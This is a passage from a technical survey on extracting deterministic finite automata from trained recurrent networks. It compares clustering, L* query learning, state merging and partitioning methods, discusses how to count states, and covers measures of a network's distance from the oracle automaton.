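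Some methods adjust the number of clusters during extraction. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici start with one cluster. They split a cluster when its vectors produce different outputs or move to different clusters on the same symbol, and they merge clusters that appear equivalent. The process ends when the machine is deterministic.

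They applied it to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in simple English sentences. An early machine with five states sometimes predicted the end of a sentence where ending it would be ungrammatical. The network never made this mistake on the test sentences, so the error came from clusters that were still too coarse.

Ginn and colleagues also split clusters with conflicting transitions, but ignore rare conflicts. They build transducers, automata that write output as they read, for tasks such as inflecting words. Training a network only to accept or reject strings did not separate its hidden states well on real language data, so they trained it to predict the output symbol at every step. Their transducers beat those learned by two classical algorithms on nearly every dataset, and matched the accuracy of handwritten transducers in Cebuano and Tajik.

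### Learning an automaton by asking questions

Query extraction uses L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns a regular language from a teacher that answers two kinds of question:

- **Membership query.** Does this string belong to the language?
- **Equivalence query.** Does this DFA recognize the language? If not, the teacher must return a *counterexample*, a string that the DFA misclassifies.

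The trained network is the teacher, and L* records its answers in an *observation table* with prefixes as rows and continuations as columns. The entry for prefix u and continuation v is 1 if the network accepts uv and 0 if it rejects it. Each distinct row becomes a state, and the row for ε becomes the start state. Reading a symbol a leads from the state for u to the state for ua.

The table must be closed and consistent before it defines a DFA. It is *closed* if extending any listed prefix by one symbol gives a row that already occurs among the listed prefixes. If an extension gives a new row, the transition has no destination, so L* adds the extended prefix to the list. The table is *consistent* if prefixes with equal rows still have equal rows after the same symbol is added to each. If they don't, the same state would have two destinations for that symbol, so L* adds a continuation that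 separates the prefixes.

For a network that recognizes the even-even language, the process runs as follows:

1. L* starts with ε as its only prefix and its only continuation. The network accepts ε but rejects a and b, so the table is not closed, and L* adds the prefix a.
2. The table now gives a two-state DFA. This DFA rejects bb, which the network accepts. L* receives bb as a counterexample and adds the prefixes b and bb.
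3. The prefixes a and b have equal rows, but the network accepts aa and rejects ba. L* adds the continuation a, which gives a three-state DFA.
4. This DFA accepts abb, which the network rejects. L* adds the prefixes ab and abb. Now b and ab have equal rows, but the network accepts bb and rejects abb, so L* adds the continuation b.

The table then has four different rows:

| Prefix | Continuation ε | Continuation a | Continuation b |
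|---|---|---|---|
| ε | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rows correspond to EE, OE, EO and OO. L* has found the Myhill–Nerode equivalence classes using only the network's answers. It always proposes a smallest DFA that fits the answers so far, so its result needs no minimization.

### Answering equivalence queries

A network can answer a membership query by reading the string. Equivalence queries are harder, because no general test can decide whether a network and a DFA agree on every string. Weiss and colleagues, who published the first version of their method in 2018, use the hidden states to search for disagreements. They divide the hidden space into cells and refine this partition only when necessary:

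1. Treat the whole hidden space as one cell.
2. Run the network and the proposed DFA together, trying every symbol from each new cell. Do not continue from a cell that the search has already explored.
3. If the network and the DFA disagree about the current string, return it to L* as a counterexample.
4. If two strings lead to the same cell but to different states of the DFA, find a continuation that distinguishes those two states. Ask the network about both strings with that continuation added.
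5. If the network contradicts the DFA on either one, return that string as a counterexample. If it confirms the DFA on both, split the cell and search again.
6. Accept the DFA when the search finishes without a conflict.

Suppose the strings a and b lead to the same cell, but the DFA sends them to different states. The continuation a distinguishes the two states, because the DFA accepts aa and rejects ba. If the network also accepts aa and rejects ba, then a and b belong in different states and the cell must be split. Weiss and colleagues split it in two by fitting a support vector machine, a classifier that leaves as wide a margin as it can between two groups of vectors.

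This search can stop too early because a coarse partition may agree with a very small DFA. Weiss and colleagues therefore make the first split along up to ten dimensions at once and check some extra strings before accepting a DFA. Without these precautions, the method often accepted a DFA with about two states, and average agreement with most networks was between 54% and 75%. Even with them, the DFA may not be equivalent to the network when the search finishes.

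### What the extracted automata revealed

Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU with 50 hidden units on each Tomita language. Their method extracted the correct DFA from all seven networks, in under a second each. They then generated 30 random DFAs with five or ten states and trained six two-layer networks on each, 180 in total. They limited extraction to 30 seconds. The table shows the averages for languages over three symbols with ten-state oracles.

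| Network | Hidden units per layer | Network's test accuracy | States in extracted DFA | Agreement with network at length 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 50 | 91% | 67.8 | 88% |
| LSTM | 100 | 99% | 23.4 | 99% |
| LSTM | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |
| GRU | 50 | 94% | 76.2 | 92% |
| GRU | 100 | 100% | 23.3 | 100% |
| GRU | 500 | 100% | 10.0 | 100% |

If L* extracts a DFA with more states than the oracle, the network has misclassified at least one string. If the network had answered every membership query correctly, the oracle would fit all the answers, and L* would never propose a larger DFA. Some of the GRUs with 100 units must have made such errors, even though their test accuracy rounds to 100%.

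A single error by the network can add many states to the extracted DFA. Suppose a network recognizes the even-even language correctly except for one string of length 20, which it wrongly accepts. A DFA that reproduces this behavior needs 25 states, the original four plus one for each of the string's 21 prefixes (including ε and the string itself). The size of an extracted DFA is therefore a poor measure of how often a network is wrong.

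The clearest case was an LSTM trained on simple email addresses, a language whose oracle has 13 states, including the dead state. The network classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but within seconds the extraction revealed that it accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign. L* then produced a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance, and ran out of time. K-means with up to 100 clusters produced a DFA that rejected every string and so revealed nothing about what the network had learned.

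Weiss and colleagues also tested languages that no DFA can fully recognize. On balanced parentheses mixed with letters, each new DFA extracted from a GRU or an LSTM usually handled one more level of nesting than the last, up to depth eight. The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the network had made no errors on its training strings.

In another test, they trained a GRU to predict the next symbol in strings with three kinds of brackets. They counted a string as accepted if the network gave enough probability to each symbol and to the ending. The extracted DFA grew from 26 states to 47 in one step, when L* began to pick up errors such as accepting [([a]]).

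More extraction time helps little when a network has learned its language badly. Weiss and colleagues raised the time limit from 50 to 1,000 seconds for 40 networks with average test accuracies of 74–79%. Depending on the type of network, the average DFA grew from 113–141 states to 728–830, but its agreement with the network on strings of length 1,000 rose only from 76–86% to 81–90%.

### Merging states in a prefix tree

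Merrill and Tsilivis avoid both equivalence queries and a fixed number of clusters. They collect a set of strings and build a *prefix tree*, a machine with a separate state for every prefix. The network supplies a hidden vector for each state and decides whether it accepts. They then merge two states if both of these conditions hold:

- Both states accept or both reject.
- The cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number that the researcher chooses. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction.

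Two strings, abba and baab, are enough to recover the oracle from the hand-made network. Their tree has nine states, one for each prefix (ε, a, ab, abb, abba, b, ba, baa and baab). The vectors for ε, abba and baab all point in the same direction, as do those for a and abb, those for b and baa, and those for ab and ba. Merging these groups leaves four states, and the branches of the tree give all eight transitions of the oracle. The merged machine contains loops, so it can classify strings of any length, while the tree could accept only strings already in it.

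The extracted DFA depends on the choice of κ. For Tomita language 2, a value of 0.5 merged too many states and left a DFA that accepted only the empty string. A value of 0.01 gave a correct DFA with many redundant states, which minimization removed. Merrill and Tsilivis justify small values of κ by considering an ideal network whose hidden numbers are all exactly −1 or 1, which trained networks only approximate. Two different vectors of 100 such numbers have a cosine similarity of at most 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 never merges them.

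With κ at 0.01 and 300 strings, the method found the correct DFA for Tomita languages 1 to 6 in all five runs. For language 7 it did so in three of five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. The k-means baseline also succeeded on the first six languages, but on language 7 it reached only 57% accuracy, and its smallest DFA had a single state. These conditions favored extraction because the networks had been trained on 100,000 strings with a label for every prefix. Longer training also helped. For language 6, a network trained for 20 passes through the data needed far fewer strings for a correct extraction than one trained for two, although both were fully accurate.

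### Very large alphabets and simpler splits

A prefix tree has a branch for every symbol, which is impossible if the inputs are arbitrary numbers. In *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) label transitions with intervals instead. The researcher first divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes. When two transitions between the same states belong to the same class, the algorithm replaces them with one whose interval covers both. Each state also stores a box that encloses its hidden vectors, and the algorithm merges states by comparing the centers of these boxes.

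Slimi and colleagues tested this on the Tomita languages and on versions in which numbers replace the two symbols. In the numeric version of language 1, for example, every number must lie between 0 and 10. For all 14 languages, the extracted automata agreed fully with the networks and had as many states as the minimal DFAs, not counting dead states. These results replace earlier ones that contained programming errors. The numeric test is fairly easy because the numbers fall into just two classes and the researchers supply the correct division. If the classes are too coarse, the same path through the tree can lead to both acceptance and rejection, and the method cannot represent the network faithfully.

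Wickramasinghe, Howe and Daviaud, in *Extracting deterministic finite automata from RNNs via hyperplane partitioning and learning*, keep L* but simplify how the hidden space is divided. When two hidden vectors h₁ and h₂ must be separated, they draw a flat boundary halfway between them, at right angles to the line that joins them. A vector x falls on one side or the other according to the sign of

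(h₂ − h₁) · (x − (h₁ + h₂)/2)

This takes one subtraction and one average and doesn't require training a classifier. In their tests, it was significantly faster than support vector machines for both LSTMs and GRUs. Starting from k-means clusters reduced the number of splits but saved no time overall.

They trained networks with 16 hidden units on the Tomita languages and 20 others, and limited extraction to ten seconds. All 14 DFAs for the Tomita languages agreed with their networks on every test string. Comparing them with the oracles gives a different picture:

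| Tomita language | States in oracle | States in DFA from LSTM | Its accuracy on the language | States in DFA from GRU | Its accuracy on the language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 99% | 4 | 99% |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 83% | 4 | 83% |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 99% | 3 | 100% |
| 7 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 5 | 100% |

For language 5, the even-even language, both DFAs have the right number of states but recognize the wrong language. They accept every string they should, but half the strings they accept are not in the language. A machine that accepted all strings of even length would get the same scores on strings of up to 15 symbols, so the networks may have learned little more than to check whether a string's length is even. A DFA for that rule needs only two states, so the extracted DFAs must differ from it on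 at least a few strings.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they need from the network and in how they fail.

| Method | Access to the network | What the researcher sets | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means clustering | hidden states and answers | number of clusters | a complete DFA that disagrees with the network |
| State merging | hidden states and answers for all prefixes | similarity threshold, sample of strings | too much merging, or missing transitions |
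| L* with a partition | hidden states and answers to chosen strings | time limit, size of the first split | a tiny DFA accepted too early, or one that keeps growing |
| L* with random strings | answers only | number of strings per equivalence query | a DFA that misses rare strings |

If the hidden states are not available, L* with random strings is the only option in the table. Mayr and Yovine proposed it in 2018, and it worked on all seven Tomita languages when Weiss and colleagues tried it. On balanced parentheses, random strings almost never contained deep nesting, so after 400 seconds the DFAs handled only two or three levels, compared with eight for the search through hidden states.

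L* with a partition is usually the best choice for a network that has learned a small regular language without errors, since it needs no guess about the number of states. If the network makes scattered errors, L* may spend all its time reproducing them. Clustering or state merging can then give a smaller, approximate machine, but that machine may leave out the errors a researcher wants to find. K-means also depends on its initial centers, so two runs on the same network can produce different DFAs.

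A time limit on extraction can also make an accurate network look inaccurate. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained an LSTM to check whether the fifth symbol from the end is a 1, a language whose oracle has 32 states. The network was 99% accurate, but after ten seconds L* had reached a 28-state DFA that agreed with the network on only 68% of strings.

It is therefore worth testing the extracted DFA against the network on new strings, including long ones, before comparing it with the oracle. That comparison can then find a string on which the DFA and the oracle disagree, if one exists. If the network agrees with the DFA on that string, the network has misclassified it, and if the network agrees with the oracle, the extraction introduced the error.

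## Counting a network's states

Once an extracted automaton agrees with its network, the simplest way to compare it with the oracle is to count its states. The count is easy to misread because researchers use "number of states" for several quantities, which can differ for the same network.

### Five kinds of count

- The number of *distinct hidden vectors* is how many different vectors the network produces on a sample of strings. Two vectors count as one if the distance between them is below a chosen tolerance.
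- The number of *clusters* is how many groups a clustering method makes of those vectors.
- The *state count before minimization* is the number of states in the extracted automaton, usually one for each cluster or distinct vector.
- The *state count after minimization* is the number that remains after merging all states that accept the same continuations.
- *State complexity* is the number of hidden states that an idealized version of the network can reach on strings of length n, as a function of n.

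The oracle is itself a minimal DFA, so only the count after minimization should equal the oracle's.

*Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) defines state complexity as the number of states an idealized network can reach on strings of length n. The idealized network is the limit that the real one approaches as all its weights grow in proportion. In this limit, each tanh unit outputs exactly −1 or 1, so a simple recurrent network with k hidden units has at most 2^k states, however long the string. A GRU also has a fixed maximum, because each unit can hold only −1, 0 or 1. In an LSTM, each entry of the memory cell can rise or fall by one at every step, so the number of states can grow in proportion to n^k.

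Trained networks can exceed these limits. Merrill trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with only two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of the form aⁿbⁿc, with n between 5 and 1,000. An idealized simple network of this size has at most four states and cannot count that far. Yet all three predicted at least 99.9% of symbols correctly when n was between 2,000 and 2,200. With a little noise added to the activations, accuracy fell to about 50% for the simple network and 54% for the GRU, but the LSTM stayed at 99.9%. State complexity therefore described the noisy networks better than the noiseless ones.

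Counting states at a single string length can also miss some. In the even-even language, strings of even length lead only to EE or OO, and strings of odd length only to OE or EO. A network with all four states therefore reaches only two of them at any one length.

### Tolerance, sample and string length

The hand-made network for the even-even language shows how much the tolerance matters. Its two numbers start at 1 and move towards a size of about 0.9575 as it reads, so strings of different lengths never give exactly the same vector. For all strings of up to ten symbols, the number of distinct vectors is:

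| Tolerance | Distinct vectors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 21 |
| 0.001 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |

With a tolerance of zero, each symbol added to the string length adds two vectors, so the count grows without limit even though the network behaves like a four-state machine. With a tolerance of 0.01, the count stays at five for strings of any length. The fifth state is the starting vector (1, 1), which lies slightly apart from the other vectors for EE.

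The last row also depends on how the researcher groups vectors. The vectors for EE and OO are about 2.7 apart, but both lie within 2 of the vectors for OE. EE and OO therefore become one state only if the researcher counts a chain of close neighbors as a single group.

A small sample can produce the right number of states by accident. The prefixes of abba give four distinct vectors at a tolerance of 0.01, and the oracle also has four states. But two of the four vectors belong to EE, and none belongs to EO.

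In trained networks, the useful range of tolerances can be narrow. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe counted states in a transformer (a network that processes all its input symbols in parallel). A tolerance much larger than the one they used gave one state throughout training, and a much smaller one gave the maximum possible number.

Clustering methods have the same problem. Muškardin and colleagues tried mean shift, which places clusters where vectors are dense. At its finest setting, it found up to 1,500 clusters in about 2,500 vectors. Those clusters almost never mixed different oracle states, but this is unsurprising because many contained very few vectors.

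One solution is to use the coarsest description that preserves the network's accuracy. Robinson (2020), in *Progress Extrapolating Algorithmic Learning to Arbitrary Sequence Lengths*, rounded each activation to one of a few equally spaced values. Robinson started with two values and increased the number until the rounded network was as accurate on validation strings as the original. To count the states at each string length, Robinson then enlarged the set of test strings until the count leveled off.

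Robinson applied this counting method to two networks that recognized balanced parentheses. One had an external memory, and its count was 76 at every length tested. The count excluded the memory's contents, except the value the network was reading, so it could stay constant even though the language is non-regular. The method also counted each combination of state and input separately, so the result is closer to the number of entries in a DFA's transition table than to its number of states.

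The other network was a Neural GPU, which works on an array of memory cells as long as its input. The number of different values a cell could hold grew roughly exponentially with string length. Robinson suggests that this growth may explain the network's errors on long strings, because finite precision limits how many values a cell can distinguish. Robinson also acknowledges that the count might still level off.

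A count that has leveled off can still miss rare states. Suppose a language contains every string with ten a's in a row. Its minimal automaton has 11 states, and a string reaches the last one only after ten consecutive a's. A sample of 100 random strings of length 20 misses that state more than half the time.

More data can also lower the state count. When Merrill and Tsilivis added strings to their prefix tree, the count after minimization fell and settled at the oracle's number of states for Tomita languages 1 to 6. For language 7, they first recovered the oracle with 135 strings, but some runs still failed with 500.

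### What a difference from the oracle means

If the minimized machine has fewer states than the oracle, it lacks distinctions required to recognize the language. The network may still make those distinctions, because extraction with too few clusters can merge states that the network keeps apart.

Extra states before minimization are usually harmless duplicates. In the networks that Muškardin and colleagues trained, k-means needed at least four times as many clusters as there were oracle states before the clusters mostly stopped mixing those states. When no cluster mixed oracle states, the automata built from the clusters minimized to the oracle.

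Extra states *after* minimization mean that the machine recognizes a different language. Either the network has learned that language or the extraction has introduced errors. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, give examples of both duplicate states and errors. They trained GRUs with ten hidden units on the Tomita languages. They then trained a second network to compress each hidden state into a code of 8 or 16 entries, each −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the hidden state from that code. They inserted this second network into the GRU, so that all information carried from one step to the next had to pass through the code, and treated each distinct code as a state.

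| Tomita language | States in oracle | 8 entries: states before → after minimization | Accuracy | 16 entries: states before → after minimization | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 → 2 | 100% | 28 → 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 3 | 13 → 3 | 100% | 14 → 3 | 100% |
| 3 | 5 | 34 → 5 | 100% | 39 → 5 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 17 → 4 | 100% | 18 → 4 | 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 192 → 115 | 96% | 316 → 4 | 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 100 → 12 | 98% | 518 → 11 | 99% |
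| 7 | 5 | 25 → 5 | 100% | 107 → 5 | 100% |

Both machines for language 5, the even-even language, come from a GRU that made no errors on its 100 test strings. The machine with 316 states minimizes to the oracle, so all its extra states are duplicates. The machine with 192 states keeps 115 after minimization and makes errors the GRU did not make, which suggests that the shorter code caused them. So the better machine can have more states before minimization. For language 6, the GRU was only 99% accurate, so the extra states could come from its errors, the extraction or both.

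The training data can also produce extra states. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) trained second-order networks only on strings of at least three symbols. The minimized machines for Tomita languages 3, 4 and 7 had 6, 5 and 7 states, while the oracles have 5, 4 and 5, a difference the researchers attribute to the minimum length. For language 4, a machine needs one extra state to reject the empty string and otherwise follow the oracle, but it needs ten states in total to reject every string shorter than three symbols. The five-state machine therefore could have learned only part of the length rule.

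### A count that rises and then collapses

Van Rossem and Saxe tracked the number of states in a network during training on a parity task. The network reads zeros and ones and must output 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. The oracle has two states, one for even and one for odd.

Their network had a single recurrent layer of 100 ReLU units. They trained it on all strings of up to ten symbols, starting from small random weights and without regularization. They counted two hidden vectors as the same state if they were closer together than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

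There were few states at first only because the small weights placed all the vectors close together. As the network learned, the count grew until the extracted machine was a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge. Eventually every transition led to a state that already existed, and the machine was finite. The error on longer strings, which had barely changed until then, dropped suddenly at all the lengths tested. The network gave correct answers on strings of up to 10,000 symbols, a thousand times longer than any in training.

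Van Rossem and Saxe found that the average distance between vectors never decreased during training, so the count did not fall merely because all the vectors were moving closer together.

In total, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged. In every pair, the two prefixes agreed on all future outputs, so merging lost no distinction that the task required. In the parity task, agreement means that both prefixes contained an even number of ones or both contained an odd number.

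Merging vectors into states explains how training on short strings can lead to correct answers at any length. Suppose every state contains at least one prefix of nine symbols or fewer, and all prefixes in a state have the same parity. Adding a symbol to the short prefix gives another training string, so the transition leads to a state with the correct new parity. Every transition is therefore correct, and the answer is correct after any number of transitions. This argument assumes that merged vectors are identical, but they are only very close, so the test on long strings is still necessary.

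### Why some duplicates merge and others remain

Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging with a simplified model of two prefixes whose hidden vectors, h₁ and h₂, are close together. Let d = h₂ − h₁, and let N be the number of continuations that follow these prefixes in the training data. For continuation i, let eᵢ be the difference between the network's outputs for the two prefixes. The main steps are:

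1. Assume that the network is flexible enough for training to move h₁ and h₂ freely. Assume also that the output after each continuation is a smooth function of the hidden vector. Close to the midpoint between h₁ and h₂, this function is almost linear, so eᵢ = Dᵢd, where the matrix Dᵢ describes its slope.
2. If the correct outputs agree for every continuation, gradient descent changes the distance according to

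   d/dt |d|² = −(1/(2τₕ)) · mean of |eᵢ|²

   where 1/τₕ is the rate at which training moves the hidden vectors. The right side is never positive, so the vectors move closer as long as the network gives them different outputs.
3. Training can also remove the difference between the outputs by flattening the slopes, at a rate 1/τ_y. Let s be the mean of |eᵢ|² divided by |d|², which measures how steep the slopes are. The equations imply that

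   s − (τₕ/(Nτ_y)) |d|²

   stays constant during training.
4. Change stops when the outputs agree, which happens when either s or d is zero. Setting s to zero gives the squared distance at which the vectors would stop:

   A = |d₀|² − (Nτ_y/τₕ) s₀

   where d₀ and s₀ are the starting values. If A is positive, the slopes flatten first and the vectors remain apart. If A is negative, the vectors merge.

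If the correct outputs differ for even one continuation, the final squared distance is

½A + √(¼A² + B)

where B is Nτ_y/τₕ times the mean squared difference between the correct outputs. B is then positive, so the distance is too, and the pair never merges.

A redundant state remains when training flattens the slopes before it brings the vectors for two prefixes together. The two prefixes get the same outputs, so merging their vectors would not reduce the training error.

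To predict which pairs merge, van Rossem and Saxe estimate the starting values from the size of the initial weights. Let G be the average factor by which one step of the untrained network changes the distance between hidden vectors, with G below 1 for small weights. Let m be the length of the shorter prefix and n the length of the shortest continuation. A pair whose correct outputs always agree then merges roughly when

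C < N · G^(n−m)

where C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture. Here n is zero, because the network already gives an output at the end of each prefix. Merging therefore becomes easier with longer prefixes, smaller initial weights and more training data.

The experiments fit this pattern. Pairs merged only when the shorter prefix had reached a certain length, so many short prefixes kept their own states. Even above that length, some pairs that could have merged did not, perhaps because their vectors never came close during training. The final machine therefore had far more than two states. Minimization reduced it to the two-state oracle because all the remaining duplicates accepted the same continuations.

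Van Rossem and Saxe also varied the amount of training data and the size of the initial weights. Every network fit its training strings, so only counting states, not training accuracy, could distinguish the networks that kept the complete tree from those that formed a finite machine. Accuracy on strings of length 100 jumped from 50% to 100% at the boundary between the two groups.

The model above predicts that two vectors whose prefixes have the same correct outputs only move closer, so it does not explain why the tree appears first. Another version lets the vectors move at different speeds, which means they can drift apart before they merge. In the trained network, this happened more often when the two prefixes differed greatly in length, as the second version predicts.

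Networks with tanh units, and networks trained on random automata with up to seven states, behaved similarly. The model explains why duplicates remain but does not predict how many, because it leaves out regularization, noise and interactions among more than two vectors.

Merrill and Tsilivis had earlier seen states merge in networks that were already fully accurate. With further training, the number of states before minimization tended to fall for Tomita languages 1 to 6, although it sometimes rose sharply. They suggest that growing weights push the hidden values towards −1 and 1, which would bring the network closer to Merrill's idealized limit.

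### Making the clusters compact

Adding noise during training can make the count depend much less on the tolerance. In *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020) trained Elman networks with 20 tanh units and added noise to each unit's input. The noise passes through tanh near zero, where the function is steep, but is mostly absorbed where the output is near −1 or 1 and the function is flat. Training therefore pushes the units that the network needs towards −1 or 1.

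They also penalized large weights, which drove unnecessary units towards zero. To stop the noise from pushing those units away from zero again, they multiplied the noise by each unit's previous value, so units near zero received almost none.

For Tomita language 3, only four of the 20 units stayed active. Each took one of two values, so 16 combinations were possible, and the network used eight. These formed eight compact clusters, and each input symbol took all the vectors in a cluster to the same next cluster. Minimizing this eight-state machine produced the five-state oracle. Some of the three extra states may come from the Elman architecture, which can force a network to split a state according to the symbol that led to it.

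The clusters were also stable. The networks had trained on strings of at most 100 symbols, but they remained 100% accurate on strings of a million. An ordinary LSTM trained on the same language began to make errors after about 300,000 symbols. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández disturbed the hidden states with random noise, the states returned to the cluster centers within a few steps. On a different task, adding numbers in base 4, six units stayed active and their activations formed 14 clusters.

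### What a count can diagnose

If the count after minimization differs from the oracle's, the extracted machine is wrong, though the network may still be right. An equal count does not prove that the machine is right, as the faulty four-state machines of Wickramasinghe and colleagues showed. Comparing the machines directly takes little extra work. The researcher begins at the two start states, follows each symbol in both machines, and checks that the two states in every pair reached together both accept or both reject.

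The difference in state counts is a poor predictor of how often the machine is wrong, because two machines with the same error rate can have very different numbers of states.

The count before minimization is more useful for comparing networks, or stages of training, using the same tolerance and sample. If the count falls after accuracy has stopped improving, the network may be merging duplicate states. But an untrained network with small weights also has a low count, so a low count is informative only if the network also answers correctly.

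## Measuring a network's distance from the oracle

A state count is a poor guide to how often a network is wrong, so researchers need other measures of its distance from the oracle. Some proposed measures compare the network's hidden states with the oracle's states, while others compare their answers. A network can be close to the oracle on one kind of measure and far from it on the other.

### Euclidean distance between states

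Dave and colleagues ask whether some class of recurrent networks can learn any regular language in such a way that its states end up close to those of the minimal DFA. They express closeness as a squared Euclidean distance:

‖Q − Q̂‖² < η

Here Q stands for the oracle's states, Q̂ for the network's states and η for a small bound. A second question of the same form is how close the states extracted from a partly trained network come to those of a stable network. Computing the first distance requires settling several things that the condition leaves open.

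An oracle state is only a name, so it has no coordinates until someone assigns them. For the even-even language, we could place the four states at the corners of a square, with EE at (1, 1), OE at (−1, 1), EO at (1, −1) and OO at (−1, −1). EE is then closer to OE than to OO. We could also give each state its own axis, with EE at (1, 0, 0, 0) and so on, which makes all four equally far apart. Both choices fit the language equally well. The hand-made network's hidden numbers settle near ±0.9575, so the squared distance between each of its states and the matching corner of the square is about 0.004. With four axes, the distance is undefined because the network's vectors have two entries and the oracle's have four.

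Each oracle state must also be matched to a cluster in the network, and four states can be paired with four clusters in 24 ways. With the right pairing, the total squared distance between the hand-made network and the square is about 0.014. Swapping EE and OO raises it to about 15.3. The paired run used to fit decoders gives the right pairing, but no one-to-one pairing exists if the network has more clusters than the oracle has states. For example, Oliva and Lago-Fernández's network had eight clusters for a five-state oracle.

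The scale of the hidden space is also a problem. In an Elman network with ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, we can multiply the initial state, the input weights and any constant terms in the hidden layer by 10, and divide the output weights by 10. Every hidden vector becomes ten times as long and every squared distance between two of them becomes 100 times as large, but the network gives exactly the same answers. Shrinking the hidden space in the same way can bring all the vectors within any chosen distance of each other, including those for different oracle states.

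A ratio of distances does not depend on overall scale. In the hand-made network, two vectors for the same oracle state are at most about 0.06 apart, while vectors for different states are at least 1.9 apart, so the ratio is about 0.03. The ratio still changes if someone rescales a single ReLU unit and adjusts its connections to compensate.

### Stability at a fixed point

Dave and colleagues also define what it means for a network to represent one state stably. Suppose the oracle stays in state q when it reads a, so δ(q, a) = q. If a network represents q well, its hidden vector should stay near one vector z while it reads a repeatedly. Each a applies the same function f to the hidden vector, so z should be a *fixed point* of f, meaning f(z) = z.

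Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that f has a fixed point if it is continuous and maps a closed, bounded and convex set into itself. A tanh network meets these conditions because its hidden vectors all lie in a cube, but a ReLU network may not, because its hidden values have no upper limit.

To test for stability, a researcher starts near the fixed point z*, applies f repeatedly and checks whether the vectors z₁, z₂, … approach z*. The error over n steps is

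e = √( (1/n) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − z*‖² )

If z* is unknown, the mean of the vectors takes its place, and e becomes their standard deviation.

This definition applies only to states with a self-loop, meaning that at least one symbol leads from the state back to itself. In Tomita language 4 (no aaa anywhere), the start state has a self-loop on b and the dead state has one on each symbol, but the states reached after one a and after two a's have none. The even-even oracle has no self-loops.

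The hand-made network shows why the loop matters. Reading a changes p to tanh(−2p), whose only fixed point is p = 0, on the boundary between even and odd. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, but this one does not correspond to any oracle state, and the network moves away from it because small deviations roughly double at each step. Reading aa, unlike reading a, returns the oracle to the same state. The two-step function has stable fixed points at p ≈ 0.9575 and p ≈ −0.9575, and near them each aa shrinks a small disturbance by a factor of about 36. The definition could therefore be extended from single symbols to strings that lead back to the same state.

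Omlin and Giles used fixed points to show that a provably stable second-order network should keep its units near their limits, where the squashing function is almost flat. But stability does not imply correctness, since a network that produces the same vector after every symbol has an error of zero and recognizes only a trivial language. Dave and colleagues instead use "stability" to mean how little accuracy varies across ten random initializations.

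### Cluster ambiguity

Coordinates and scale matter less if one asks only whether hidden states that lie together belong to the same oracle state. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden-State Vectors and Semantic Structures*, measure this with an *ambiguity* score based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a group is mixed. For a cluster k it is

amb(k) = − Σ_q (n_qk / n_k) log (n_qk / n_k)

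where n_k is the number of vectors in the cluster and n_qk is the number of those that belong to oracle state q. The base of the logarithm is the number of oracle states, which keeps the score between 0 and 1. A cluster with vectors from only one state scores 0, and a cluster with equal numbers from every state scores 1.

Suppose a cluster for the even-even language has 80 vectors from OE and 20 from EO. The score is

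−(0.8 log₄ 0.8 + 0.2 log₄ 0.2) ≈ 0.36

The score for a whole clustering is either the simple average of its clusters' scores or an average weighted by cluster size. If the mixed cluster has 100 vectors and three pure clusters have 300 each, the simple average is 0.09 and the weighted average is 0.036. The weighted average can therefore be low even when the network confuses two rare states in a small cluster.

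Scores are hard to compare across languages whose oracles differ in size. An even split between two oracle states scores 1 if the oracle has two states, 0.5 if it has four and 0.28 if it has twelve, although the confusion is the same in each case.

Muškardin and colleagues call a clustering with a score of zero *perfect*, even if several clusters share one oracle state.

They chose ambiguity over normalized mutual information, a more common measure of clustering quality, because normalized mutual information penalizes harmless duplicate clusters. Suppose the four oracle states occur equally often. Eight equal clusters that never mix states have a normalized mutual information of 0.8 (if the normalization uses the mean of the two entropies). Four equal clusters in which 5% of the vectors come from a wrong state can score higher, at 0.86, although some of the evidence for the resulting automaton's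 transitions would be wrong. Ambiguity ranks the eight clusters as better, with a score of 0 compared with 0.14 for the four.

But ambiguity has the opposite weakness, because it is also 0 when every vector has its own cluster. The score therefore means little without the number of clusters.

### How cleanly trained networks cluster

The 2024 paper is a later version of the 2023 study by Muškardin and colleagues. It covers 1,950 networks, including the 1,350 for regular languages described earlier. The other 600 learned context-free languages, the next class up in complexity, which includes the Dyck languages. Each of these 600 was more than 80% accurate.

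For a context-free language, the reference is a *pushdown automaton*, which has a finite set of locations and a stack that can grow without limit. Its full state includes everything on the stack, so labeling each hidden vector with it would give too many labels to be useful. Muškardin and colleagues tried three shorter labels: the location alone, the location with the stack's height, and the location with the stack's top symbol.

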